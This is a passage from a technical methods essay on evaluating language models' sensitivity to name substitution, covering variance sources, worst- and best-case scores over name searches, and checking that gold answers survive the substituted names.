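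Other shared factors, such as problem templates, can make a score much more variable. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested a small maths model on sets of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. About three quarters of the variance in success was between templates, so further problems from the same template added little information.

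Qiu relates the two designs with a standard formula from survey sampling. If V items share a source, the standard deviation grows by a factor of about √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where ρ is the share of the variance that items from one source have in common. For names, ρ is σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_c²). In the table above, ρ is only 1%, but a name shared by 1,000 items more than triples the standard deviation.

The formula assumes a practically unlimited supply of sources, so it underestimated the increase by 13–21% on GSM-Symbolic, where the samples included a large share of the available templates. A similar correction applies to names if a tester draws them without repeats from a small pool, such as 58 countries.

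Reading comprehension falls between the two designs. Several SQuAD questions share a passage, so if the tester substitutes one name per passage, those questions also share a name. Their results are then not independent, and the tester should treat the passage as the unit when calculating the variance. Ignoring shared passages can also make ordinary error bars much too small. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports that the standard error on DROP, another test with many questions per passage, was 1.34 points after allowing for the shared passages and 0.44 without.

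Confidence intervals that ignore a shared factor become less reliable as the test set grows. Messing ran simulations of confidence intervals for chatbot comparisons in which a single model with a single prompt judged all the answers. With 2,000 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the intervals but left them centred on the average for that one judge and prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) concludes that the error from how a particular judge treats a particular system can likewise be reduced only by adding judges, not items. Similarly, a tester who uses one name throughout needs more names, however many items there are.

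### Separating names from other sources of variance

The random-substitution deviation measures only the variation caused by differences between the copies. A model's score would also vary with a different sample of test items, another training run or, for many models, another run on the same text. Each of these sources of variation needs its own control.

| Source | What the tester varies | What stays the same |
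|---|---|---|
| Names | The name in each item | Items, trained model, decoding |
| Test items | The sample of items, usually by calculation | Trained model, with results averaged over names and runs |
| Training seed | Random starting values and order of the training data | Items, names, training data, decoding |
| Random decoding | Repeated runs on identical text | Items, names, trained model |

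Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions, so the standard error of the accuracy is √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/n), where n is the number of questions. For a model with 80% accuracy on 218 pairs, the standard error is 2.7 percentage points, about five times the deviation that Balasubramanian and colleagues found from changing company names.

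This figure already includes the variance from names if each item appears once with a random name. In the 100-item example, the total was 3.20 points and the part due to names was 1.43, so the part due to items alone was √(3.20² − 1.43²), or 2.87. To estimate the item part from real data, the tester averages each item's results over the K copies and computes the variance of these averages. Because K is finite, some of that variance comes from names, and the tester has to subtract that part. Wang compared two models with five answers per question and found that omitting the equivalent correction for repeated answers caused a relative error of 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

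The error bar should include item variance only when the claim extends beyond the benchmark's own questions. *New Report*, published in 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. "This model's score on these 218 pairs varies by half a point with the company names" is a claim about fixed questions, so its error bar needs only the name variance. For a claim about how well the model detects paraphrases in general, the error bar should also include the item variance.

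The usual formula is unreliable for small test sets such as the 82 sentences with country names. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson intervals, which still have some width when a model gets everything right, or Bayesian intervals, which also work for F scores.

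To compare two models, the tester should run both on the same copies and analyse the difference on each item. The effects of items and names that are difficult for both models then largely cancel out. If the two models' results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference.

**Training seeds.** Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data usually gives two slightly different models, because the starting values of some parameters and the order of the examples are random. *Signal and Noise* defines seed noise as the standard deviation of the final scores across several such runs, and the 2025 paper measures the effect of data order separately. If the names also change between runs, the result will include variation from the names as well as from training.

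*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that a model's scores varied between training runs by about twice the ±3.4-point sampling error expected for a test of 1,000 items. The runs used different seeds but the same data, training recipe and test items. The model always chose its most probable next word, so decoding added no randomness.

A training seed, like a shared name, affects all the items at once. Wang points out that averaging the variances of single questions is therefore invalid for training seeds, although it works for repeated answers. The ten-copy results of 2020 describe particular trained models, so a retrained paraphrase model might have a similar random-substitution deviation but make errors on different companies. To find out, a tester would have to run several retrained models on the same ten copies.

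**Random decoding.** If a model chooses its words at random, its answer can change even when the name stays the same. Let q_im be the probability of a right answer on item i with name m. Then p_i is the average of q_im over the names, and the variance for the item has two parts:

p_i(1 − p_i) = variance of q_im over names + average of q_im(1 − q_im).

Suppose a model answers an item correctly 90% of the time with half the names and 50% of the time with the others. Then p_i is 0.7 and the total variance is 0.21. Names account for 0.04 of this and random decoding for 0.17. If the tester ran the model once on each copy and attributed all the variation to names, the estimated variance due to names would be about five times too large.

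To separate the two parts, the tester runs the model several times on each text without changing the name, and subtracts the variance between these runs. With only one run per text, the tester can't distinguish the interaction between name and item from chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* makes the same point about judges and uses three runs for each combination.

Miller advises against reducing this noise by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable next word, unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting, because it can increase the variation between questions. It can exaggerate the effect of names in the same way. If the right answer to a yes-or-no question has a probability of 52% with Facebook and 48% with Microsoft, random decoding gives almost the same results for both, but at a temperature of zero the model is always right with Facebook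 and always wrong with Microsoft.

Even without random decoding, repeated runs may disagree, because small rounding errors can change which word is most probable. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured this by running four models under 12 runtime configurations, and according to Messing the standard deviation of accuracy reached nine points. A tester should therefore run all the copies on the same set-up.

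## What the gap between worst and best measures

In the 2020 experiments, the gap between worst-case and best-case scores was 19 to 26 times the deviation under random substitution, even though both came from the same models, test items and pools of names. Both depend on p_i, the share of names in the pool with which the model gets item i right, but in different ways.

### The expected worst and best scores

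Suppose that the tester marks each item simply as right or wrong, that the model always gives the same answer to the same text, and that the B names for each item are independent random draws from the pool. The version of item i in the worst-case set is right only if the model is right with all B names. The version in the best-case set is right unless the model is wrong with all of them. The expected scores on the item are therefore

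worst = p_i^B

best = 1 − (1 − p_i)^B

spread = 1 − p_i^B − (1 − p_i)^B.

The last line is the probability that at least one of the B names leads to a right answer and at least one leads to a wrong answer. Averaged over the test set, the spread in accuracy is the share of items that the model answered correctly with some of the B names and wrongly with others.

Researchers use the same formulas for repeated attempts at a task. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k attempts. The older pass@k is the chance that it succeeds in at least one. The worst-case and best-case scores are these two measures with names in place of attempts.

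Take a hypothetical test set of 200 items. The model gets 150 right with every name and 24 wrong with every name. It gets each of the other 26 right with 70% of the names. The expected score with random names is (150 + 26 × 0.7)/200 = 84.1%, and the variance formula for random substitution gives a deviation of √(26 × 0.7 × 0.3)/200, or 1.17 points. The search gives these expected results:

| Budget B | Worst (%) | Best (%) | Spread (points) |
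|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.10 | 84.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 81.37 | 86.83 | 5.46 |
| 4 | 78.12 | 87.89 | 9.77 |
| 10 | 75.37 | 88.00 | 12.63 |
| 50 | 75.00 | 88.00 | 13.00 |

With 50 names, the search almost certainly finds one that leads to a correct answer and one that leads to a wrong answer for each of the 26 name-dependent items, so the gap between the best and worst scores is 26/200.

The tester has to apply the formulas to each item before averaging. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) make this point about repeated attempts in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Averaging first and then raising the average score of 0.841 to the 50th power gives a worst-case score of 0.02% instead of 75%.

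Scores that can take more than two values, such as a sentence's F0.5, need a more general formula. Let F_i(v) be the share of names with which item i scores v or lower. The highest of B scores is v or lower only if all of them are, which has probability F_i(v)^B. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) uses this formula for the best result among several training configurations. By the same reasoning, the lowest score is above v with probability (1 − F_i(v))^B.

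### How the budget changes the spread

Trying another name can lower an item's lowest score or leave it as it is, and can raise the highest or leave it. With right-or-wrong items, the spread can therefore only grow with B. (F0.5 over a whole test set can break this rule, because the search only approximates its extremes.)

How fast the spread grows with the number of draws, B, depends on how rare the harmful and helpful names are. In the worked example, the spread is almost at its maximum at B = 10, because 30% of the names cause an error on each name-dependent item. If the model gets an item wrong with only 2% of names, the chance of finding such a name is 1 − 0.98^10 = 18% with ten draws, 64% with 50, and 98% with the 200 attempts that ENTRE allows. Once the search has found one, the item adds as much to the spread as an item the model gets wrong with half of all names.

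Drawing names without repeats also matters when the pool is small. If just one of 58 countries causes an error, 50 independent draws will include it 58% of the time, but 50 draws without repeats will include it 86% of the time.

The budget can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose that on 200 items, model X has 40 that it fails with 2% of names, model Y has 20 that it fails with 30% of names, and names make no difference to the rest. At B = 10 the spread is 3.7 points for X and 9.7 for Y, so X looks much less sensitive. At B = 50 it is 12.7 for X and 10.0 for Y. *Show Your Work* (2019) reports the same problem in model tuning, where the model that scores better can depend on the budget. It recommends publishing the expected best result as a function of the number of trials, and a tester could report the expected worst-case and best-case scores over names in the same way.

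Two spreads are therefore comparable only if they use the same budget, pool and metric. The pool matters because p_i is a share of that pool, so adding unusual names may change every p_i even if the model stays the same.

If two tests try different numbers of names per item, a tester who has saved all the results can calculate the spread for the smaller number without running the model again. Suppose the model got an item right with c of N randomly drawn names. The estimated chance that it would be right with all of B names is the number of ways to choose B names from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose B from all N. For 45 successes in 50 draws and B = 10, this is 31.1%. Raising 45/50 to the tenth power gives 34.9%. Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut overestimates the chance on average, which would make the spread look too small.

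Extrapolating to a larger budget of names is harder. If a model gets an item right with all 50 names tested, it could still fail on up to about 6% of the names in the pool, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### Reporting the number of names tried

Tests of code-writing models show a good way to report a worst case. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, made small changes to programming problems, such as renaming a function or rewording the description, that should not affect the solution. Their main measure, Robust Pass, is the share of problems that a model solves in all s changed versions. They write it as RP_s@k, so anyone who quotes the measure also quotes s. In their tests the drop in performance grew with s and then began to level off, and they recommend s = 5 to balance severity against the amount of testing. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) still uses this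 notation. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025) also uses s = 5, and adds a milder measure that requires success on only some of the five versions.

The label "RP_5" can also mislead, because the main results on reworded descriptions required a model to solve five versions for each of ten kinds of change, which could mean up to 50 versions of a problem. A tester who reports name substitutions should give the total number of names tried per item, such as "worst-case F1, B = 50, Fortune 500 companies".

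The word "spread" has another meaning in research on prompts. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed details of a prompt's layout, such as colons, spaces and capital letters. They define spread as the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst, with each layout applied to the whole test set. The median spread among ten random layouts was 7.5 points. They call such figures lower bounds because testing 20 layouts instead of 10 would widen the spread by at least another 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

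The spread between layouts also grows with the search budget, but gains on some items can cancel losses on others. That can't happen in the worst-best spread for names, because the search picks a name separately for each item. In the worked example, the expected range among 50 random copies of the test set is about 4.5 standard deviations, or 5.3 points, whereas a search over 50 names per item gives a spread of 13.0 points. A 13-point spread from names is therefore not evidence that names matter more than layout does when its spread is 7.5 points.

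### Why the spread is so much larger than the deviation

At B = 2 the two measures contain the same information. The expected spread is then the average of 2p_i(1 − p_i), and the variance of the random score is the sum of p_i(1 − p_i) divided by n². If s is the random-substitution deviation,

spread at B = 2 = 2ns².

In the worked example this is 2 × 200 × 0.0117², or 5.5 points.

As the budget grows, the spread approaches the share of name-dependent items, however rarely each of them fails, while the variance still depends on how often they fail. An item that fails with 2% of names contributes 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.02 to the sum in the variance formula, about a tenth of the 0.21 from an item that fails with 30%.

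The number of items also matters. With 800 items in the same proportions, the spread at B = 50 would still be 13.0 points, but the deviation would halve to 0.58 because gains and losses cancel more completely in a longer test. The ratio of spread to deviation would rise from 11 to 22, even though the model's sensitivity to names had not changed.

In 2020, the ratio was about 19 for paraphrase detection, 21 for error correction with changed person names and 26 for coreference. These ratios can't be used to rank the tasks by sensitivity, because the tasks have different metrics and numbers of items. In all three tasks, the results on many items depended on the name, while the average hardly changed.

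Recent models' answers to individual questions can also change with the name used. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) asked 13 models factual questions and replaced the name in each question with another name for the same thing, such as an abbreviation. In every class of model, including the strongest proprietary ones, some answers switched between right and wrong. This test differs from name substitution because the question is still about the same thing.

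### Checking the paraphrase result

Paraphrase detection is the best task for checking the formulas against real data because it has only two possible answers, so any change in the prediction changes whether it is correct. In the other tasks, a model can switch from one wrong answer to another, which lowers stability without adding to the spread. About 29 of the 218 pairs (13.2%) were unstable in the search by Balasubramanian and colleagues. The spread in accuracy should therefore be about 13 points, but the reported spread is 10.1.

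The two figures are compatible because the reported one is in F1. Suppose that 148 of the 218 pairs are paraphrases, the usual proportion in this corpus, and that with the best names the model recognises 130 of them and correctly rejects 59 of the other 70 pairs. Suppose also that with the worst names it misses 15 of those 130 paraphrases and wrongly accepts 14 of the 59 pairs it had rejected. Accuracy then falls from 86.7% to 73.4%, a spread of 13.3 points, while F1 falls from 90.0% to 79.9%, a spread of 10.1. The true counts may be different, but this example shows that 29 unstable pairs can produce the published scores.

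When the metric is accuracy and the budget is large, the random mean's position between the worst and best scores, as a fraction of the gap, equals the average p_i of the name-dependent items. In the worked example, 84.1% is 70% of the way from 75% to 88%. For paraphrase detection, the mean of 85.53 is 56% of the way from 79.90 to 90.03. The small deviation under random substitution suggested that about 95% of names give the same outcome on a typical unstable pair.

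Both figures are consistent with the model getting about 16 of the 29 pairs right with nearly all names and the other 13 wrong with nearly all names. If so, much of the spread comes from unusual names, some of which spoil a right answer while others happen to correct a wrong one. A search with two names per pair instead of 50 would have found a spread of only 1 or 2 points. This estimate is rough because it applies formulas for accuracy to F1 scores, but it shows how much the reported spread of 10 points depends on the number of names tried.

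### What can make a spread large or small

A model that is always wrong has a spread of zero. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) compares two imaginary models that both average 50%. One has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while the other always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. If the randomness came from the choice of names, the first model would have a spread of nearly 100 points at B = 50, and the second would have a spread of zero. On 200 items, the standard deviation of the first model's score under random substitution would be only 3.5 points.

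Real models can differ in this way when they repeat a task. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran current models eight times on each task. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both passed 29% of single attempts, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight attempts on 16% of the tasks and Kimi K3 did so on fewer than 1%.

An improvement can also increase the spread. Suppose a new version of the model in the worked example gets the 24 hopeless items right with 30% of names. Its average rises from 84.1% to 87.7% and its worst-case score stays at 75%, but its spread nearly doubles, from 13 to 25 points. The new version would look worse on spread alone, although no item has become harder for it.

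Something similar may have happened in *ReCode*. Averaged over all kinds of change, the largest of three related models solved 21.7% of problems in the worst case, and the smallest solved 17.4%. But the largest model's results also changed more often, from correct to incorrect or the reverse, on 35.9% of problems compared with 27.9% for the smallest. Wang and colleagues take this as a possible sign of overfitting. It may also be that a stronger model is able to solve more problems, so there are more answers that a small change can make right or wrong. Wang and colleagues advise reporting the worst case, the relative loss and the share of changed results together.

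Random decoding can produce a large spread even if names have no effect. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 69% of single attempts, but it passed all eight attempts on 44% of tasks and at least one on 87%. The 43-point spread between the last two figures comes from repeating the same tasks. A tester who ran each of eight names once and found the same spread might therefore have measured only chance. Repeated runs with one unchanged name again give the baseline, which here is the spread between the worst and best of B runs.

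### When each score matters

The mean over random names is the relevant score for someone who will run the model once on each text, with names like those in the pool. In the worked example, such a user can expect 84% of the answers to be right, whatever the spread. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) used this measure in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, averaging over five renamed copies of each test set. When they replaced the names in the answers with real names from databases, BERT's share of exactly correct answers fell from 73.4% to 50.4% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with web pages as passages. A drop this large in the mean is serious for ordinary users, and they found it without searching for harmful names.

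The random-substitution deviation matters when comparing scores from copies with different names. In the worked example, the same model's scores on two such copies could easily differ by 2 points.

The worst-case score gives each item the least favourable of the names tried, so it is a lower bound rather than a forecast of ordinary use. In the worked example, a random copy would score as low as 75% only if all 26 name-dependent items received a bad name, which has a probability of about 1 in 39 trillion. In the 2020 experiments, the worst-case scores were 10 to 15 deviations below the random means.

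The worst case is realistic for some uses. If a company sends the same letter to 50 clients and changes only the name, p_i^50 is the chance that a model processes all 50 copies correctly. If the letters were the 200 items of the worked example, the model would get a quarter of them wrong for at least one client. The worst case also matters when someone chooses the name to cause an error. If a seller can invent company names for a fraudulent advertisement and test them on the moderation model first, the seller needs only one that gets through.

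Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range of scores when researchers compare models, when the task has social consequences, or when someone claims that a model has a general ability. They accept a single prompt layout when a developer has found one that works. This exception does not apply easily to names, because the developer controls the prompt's layout but usually not the names in users' texts.

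The best-case score has fewer direct uses, since a user normally has no gold answers. *τ-bench* associates success in at least one attempt with tasks such as programming, where automatic tests can identify the correct solution without them. The best case helps with diagnosis, because an item that is still wrong in the best-case set probably has a problem other than its name. In the worked example, 24 of the 200 items are still wrong in that set.

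A right answer in the best-case set is weaker evidence because it can be luck. Dragoi and colleagues describe a set of probability problems with only 30 possible answers, on which a model given 8,192 attempts solved every problem at least once. In a yes-or-no task, one changed prediction is enough to make the best-case answer right.

Dragoi and colleagues propose measuring the share of problems that a model solves in at least a given proportion of attempts, which avoids both extremes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes a related proposal to tolerate errors on a small share of altered inputs during training. It describes average performance as too brittle a goal and worst-case performance as too conservative. For names, a tester could report the share of items that the model gets right with at least 95% of the names in the pool, so an item it gets wrong with 2%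 of names would count but one it gets wrong with 30% would not. Trying more names steadily lowers the worst-case score, but it would only make this figure more precise.

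## Checking that the correct answer survives the new name

The worst-case, best-case and random scores are valid only if the gold answer, with names updated, is still correct after the substitution. If it isn't, a sensible prediction counts as an error.

### Names that carry part of the answer

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, tested models that rate how toxic or positive a comment is. They assumed that the rating shouldn't depend on which person the comment mentions, but they also give a counterexample. "He is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores, because each comparison relies on what readers know about the man. A model that gave both sentences the same score would pass an invariance test but score at least one of them wrongly.

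They reply that the assumption can fail in single sentences while trends over a whole corpus still indicate systematic bias, so a tester should use a corpus with varied contexts. This works for an average, which a few such failures among a thousand comments can barely change, but not for a worst-case score. If the original sentence compares someone to Gandhi and the name pool includes Hitler, the search will probably select Hitler.

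A new name can change the correct answer in less obvious ways. "I live in Greece" needs no correction, but "I live in Netherlands" needs "the". A model that adds "the" is right, but its edit counts as a false alarm because the gold edits come from the sentence about Greece. A substitution that makes a sentence factually false may still be a fair test. Balasubramanian and colleagues changed Egypt to China in a learner's sentence about living in Port Said. The model inserted "and" before "living" in the original sentence but not in the new one. Port Said isn't in China, but the grammar of the sentence is the same, so the correct edits are too.

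In reading comprehension, the passage has to contain enough evidence for the answer without the name. TriviaQA's questions were matched to web pages automatically, and a page that contains the answer doesn't always support it. Suppose a question asks for a British author and the passage mentions Jack Higgins without giving his nationality. A reader who knows of Higgins can answer, but no reader can if the passage gives him an invented name. Yan and colleagues found that scores fell most on TriviaQA and another automatically matched dataset. They attribute this to what models learn from such data, but some of the renamed questions may have become unanswerable.

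*CineSubBench* (2026), a test based on film subtitles, lists what one substitution can change at the same time, including gender cues, cultural associations, word frequency and tokenization (how the model splits a word into pieces). Changes to gender cues or cultural associations can alter what a text implies, but changes to word frequency or tokenization should never change the correct answer.

### Faults in the replacement

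Other problems come from the replacement procedure, and *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides several examples. Ju, Wang and Zhang made 99,094 items from SQuAD and TriviaQA by replacing the answer in the passage with another name of the same type, mainly to train models to follow a passage instead of their memory.

Substitution can miss a mention of the original name. In a printed example about the rufiyaa, a currency, the gold answer changes from the Maldives to Sri Lanka, but the Maldives remains in the passage. Unless this is a misprint, a model that reads the passage correctly is marked wrong.

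A new name can also have the wrong gender. Ju and colleagues didn't divide their list of persons by gender, and Saint Bernadette Soubirous became Kiyomori, the name of a twelfth-century Japanese warlord. The question still works because the printed sentence contains no pronoun. Balasubramanian and colleagues used separate lists of male and female names, but this didn't prevent every mismatch. In one of their sentences, evidently about *Tom Sawyer*, the villain is "Injuin Joe" in one version and Abigale in the other, and both versions call the villain "he".

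A substituted place name can contradict the rest of the passage. When Ju and colleagues replaced Chicago with Amritsar, an Indian city, the actor David Soul came from "Amritsar, Illinois" in the edited passage, which also mentioned the "Amritsar White Sox". Amritsar is still his birthplace in the passage, so the new gold answer is defensible, but a question about his home country would be much harder to grade.

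Finally, a name may also be an ordinary word. Ju and colleagues' program ignores capitals when it replaces a name, so if the answer were the surname May, it would also replace the verb "may". Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *ALIAS* when they renamed the parts of specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how computer systems behave. Replacing these names wherever they occurred would have damaged 45 of the plain-English task descriptions, so they left lowercase words unchanged unless grading required the new name.

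When the model mistakes a name for an ordinary word but a human reader wouldn't, the model has made a real error. For example, BERT splits "Injuin" into "In" and "juin", and the error-correction model deleted the name, perhaps because it treated "In" as a preposition.

The grader can also introduce errors when the renamed text is fine. In 78 of the 111 tasks that Bisharat and colleagues used, the grader required at least one exact name that the description never mentioned. A model could sometimes guess the original name from convention, but once the researchers replaced it with a random string, even a correct specification would fail. On the 90 tasks that they could grade in two ways, renaming lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by 10.4 points when the grader required exact names. When the grader compared only how the specified systems behaved, the score fell by 3.1 points, with a 95% interval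 that included zero.

### What researchers checked

Balasubramanian and colleagues corrected the automatic tags by hand, which reduced the risk of missed mentions in the paraphrase data. But they don't report checking whether the gold answers still hold in the sentences that the search selected.

Yan and colleagues inspected 30 TriviaQA items for each type of name.

| Type | Replaceable parts of the name identified correctly | All mentions found and replaced |
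|---|---|---|
| Persons | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Organisations | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Countries, states and cities | 93.3% | 96.7% |

The last column shows only whether the program found every mention in the passage. Nobody answered the questions again to check that the new gold answer was right. Even if no item had both kinds of fault, they would affect at most 20% of the items of any type, so at these rates they couldn't fully explain BERT's 23-point loss on TriviaQA. But the samples are small. The figure for persons is 26 out of 30, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 95%.

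Ju and colleagues ran four automatic checks on 200 random items, and all 200 passed. The checks tested whether the passage contained the new name, no longer contained the old one, had changed at all and was a reasonable length. The result is unsurprising, because the program had already discarded items that lacked the new name or hadn't changed. All 200 items also came from the SQuAD half of the data, whereas the Maldives and Amritsar examples come from TriviaQA.

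Ju and colleagues call these checks necessary but not sufficient. They acknowledge, among other limitations, that the program doesn't update pronouns or abbreviations, that some places are implausible, and that they didn't use a language-inference model to look for contradictions. They add that the missing pronoun updates had no effect in the audit of 200 items, but none of the four checks could have detected such an effect.

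### Why a search finds the faulty names

Suppose 1% of the candidate names break the gold answer in any given item. Random substitution will then break the answer in about 1% of items. A search tries many names per item, and the chance that at least one of B independent draws breaks the answer is 1 − 0.99^B, which is 39.5% for B = 50.

| Share of names that break the answer | B = 1 | B = 10 | B = 50 | B = 200 |
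|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.0% | 13.9% | 45.2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |

If a new name changes the correct answer but the gold answer stays the same, a model that answers the new text correctly scores badly, and the worst-case rule keeps that faulty version. With 1% faulty names and 50 draws per question, a model that always answers the new text correctly would score 99% on average under random substitution, 60.5% in the worst case and 100% in the best. The 39.5-point gap between worst and best would come entirely from the tester's mistakes.

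Faulty substitutions can also raise the best-case score. Suppose two sentences are paraphrases, but the model says they aren't, whichever valid name is used. If a faulty substitution makes their meanings differ and the model now calls them paraphrases, its answer is wrong for the new text but counts as correct because it matches the original gold label.

A fault rate of just 0.3% could produce the instability in the 2020 paraphrase data if every fault changed the prediction. Faults probably don't explain most of the 29 or so unstable pairs, since company names seldom affect whether two sentences are paraphrases and both printed examples look sound. But only inspecting the selected pairs could show whether this is right.

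A random audit that finds no faults gives little protection when a search tries many names for each item. If human judges found no fault in 200 random substitutions, the true fault rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a search that draws 50 names for each item would include at least one faulty name in 53% of items.

This applies to faults that occur only with some names, such as a missing "the" before a country name that needs it. If the program misses a mention of the original name, the item is faulty whatever the new name is. Such faults can lower the random mean as much as the worst-case score, so a small random-substitution deviation doesn't rule them out.

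Searches that change ordinary words can also change the correct answer. *TCAB* (2022), a collection of such attacks, includes one that replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in a negative review, which made the review positive. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) rejected about 90% of the examples that automatic attacks generated. Automatic filters removed many of these, often because an example fooled one model but not the others. Of the examples that passed the filters, human annotators disagreed too much on 30–40%, and on another 20–30% they agreed that the correct label had changed. These rates don't carry over to names, because swapping one company for another should reverse an answer much less often than swapping adjectives does.

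### People as a control

People can check directly whether the answer has survived by doing the task on the new text. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for medical advice in *Sense and Sensitivity*. They changed the patient's gender or the tone of the description rather than names, but the design would also work for names.

Before changing patients' gender, the researchers removed cases containing words such as "pregnant" or "prostate", where gender could matter medically. Three physicians then read each version and decided whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case. In one analysis, the researchers kept only the cases in which the majority verdict was the same for both versions, which removed 9% to 27% of cases, depending on the change and the question. They also recalculated each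 model's original score on only the remaining cases.

On these cases, physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while that of the five models, which included GPT-4o, fell by 1.3 to 14.2 points. The physicians' accuracy was stable partly because the researchers kept cases in which the physicians' majority answer hadn't changed. The models' losses are more informative, because the researchers didn't use the models' answers to choose the cases. Gourabathina and colleagues also caution that an unchanged yes-or-no verdict doesn't prove that two descriptions are medically equivalent.

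Some of the removed cases may have been sound. If each physician independently gave the usual verdict 90% of the time, the majority verdicts of two three-physician panels would differ on about 5% of cases even if both panels read the same text. Having a second panel read the original text would show how much disagreement to expect.

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) shows the value of having people label the original texts too. Participants gave the expected label to 71.9% of texts altered by word-level attacks and 88.8% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 points of the 28% error rate.

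Annotators should answer the test item itself, without seeing the original text, the gold answer or the model's prediction. A tester could then apply the rule Wang and colleagues used, keeping an item only if at least four of five annotators agree on a label and it matches the original one. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking annotators whether a change preserves the meaning, rather than whether the two texts are similar, because people may call texts similar when only a few words differ. Neither question suits names, since a sentence about Microsoft doesn't mean the same as one about Facebook.

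### Correcting the scores

Annotators should check the items that the search selected. For the paraphrase data, they need to check only the unstable pairs. There are about 29 of these, each in two versions, so having five annotators judge every text would take about 290 judgements of 58 texts. Mixing in some original items and some with random substitutions would provide a baseline and keep annotators from expecting a fault in every item.

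If the worst name for an item is faulty, the tester can take the worst remaining name from the saved results and check that one too. In the earlier example of 200 items, the worst-case score was 75% and the best-case score was 88%. Suppose annotators find that the model failed 6 of the 26 name-dependent items only with faulty names. The corrected worst-case score is then 78%, and the spread shrinks from 13 points to 10.

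Deleting the six items is simpler, but the tester must delete them from every version of the test set, including the original. The scores on the remaining 194 items are then 77.3% and 87.6%. Deletion also discards evidence if a valid name would have caused an error in the same item.

Annotators won't agree on every item, so the tester can report the score with the doubtful ones counted both ways. Bisharat and colleagues did something similar for their behaviour-based grader by counting as correct every output that passed only the name-based test. This raised the loss for Claude Opus 4.8 from 3.1 points to 5.1.

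Filtering the pool in advance can remove ordinary words, countries that need an article and names of uncertain gender. It can't remove every clash, because a valid city name may not fit the surrounding text, as when Amritsar comes before "Illinois". The filter also shouldn't depend on the tested model's answers, or it may remove valid names just because the model handles them badly. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* avoids this by excluding 17 unresolved or name-dependent items before the evaluation. If a very strict filter leaves only common, unambiguous names, the test no longer covers the unusual names that appear in real texts.

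## Comparing chosen names and kinds of names

The worst-case, best-case and random scores show how much a model's results vary with names, but not which names cause the variation. The search picks a different name for each item, and random substitution mixes easy and hard names in every copy. A tester has to put a chosen name, or names of a chosen kind, into many texts to learn whether one name is harder for the model than another, or whether rare or foreign names are harder than familiar ones.

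### The same names in every comment

Prabhakaran and colleagues did this with their Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis. Let f(x) be a model's score for a comment x, and f(x_n) its score after the tester inserts the name n. They define four measures over a set of comments and a list of names:

- **ScoreSens** belongs to a single name. It is the average of f(x_n) − f(x) over all comments.
- **ScoreDev** is the standard deviation of f(x_n) across the names, calculated for each comment and then averaged over comments.
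- **ScoreRange** is the highest f(x_n) minus the lowest, again calculated for each comment and then averaged.
- **LabelDist** concerns yes-or-no labels. A threshold turns each score into "toxic" or "not toxic". If A is the set of comments labelled toxic in their original form and B the set labelled toxic with name n, the Jaccard distance between them is 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. LabelDist is the average of this distance over the names.

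None of these metrics uses a gold answer, so they measure change rather than harm. ScoreRange resembles the worst-best spread, and neither shrinks as the tester adds names.

Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 comments from each of four sources: Facebook pages of politicians, Facebook pages of other public figures, Reddit, and the fitness forum Fitocracy. Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "she". Starting from comments that already named someone could have tied the sample to the kinds of people those names suggest. They replaced the pronoun with the name of a controversial person, chosen by how often that person's Wikipedia page was edited. Such names should affect the model's scores more than ordinary ones.

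| Measure | Facebook, politicians | Facebook, public figures | Reddit | Fitocracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScoreRange, toxicity | 0.107 | 0.118 | 0.107 | 0.103 |
| ScoreRange, sentiment | 0.360 | 0.420 | 0.376 | 0.364 |
| ScoreDev, toxicity | 0.022 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
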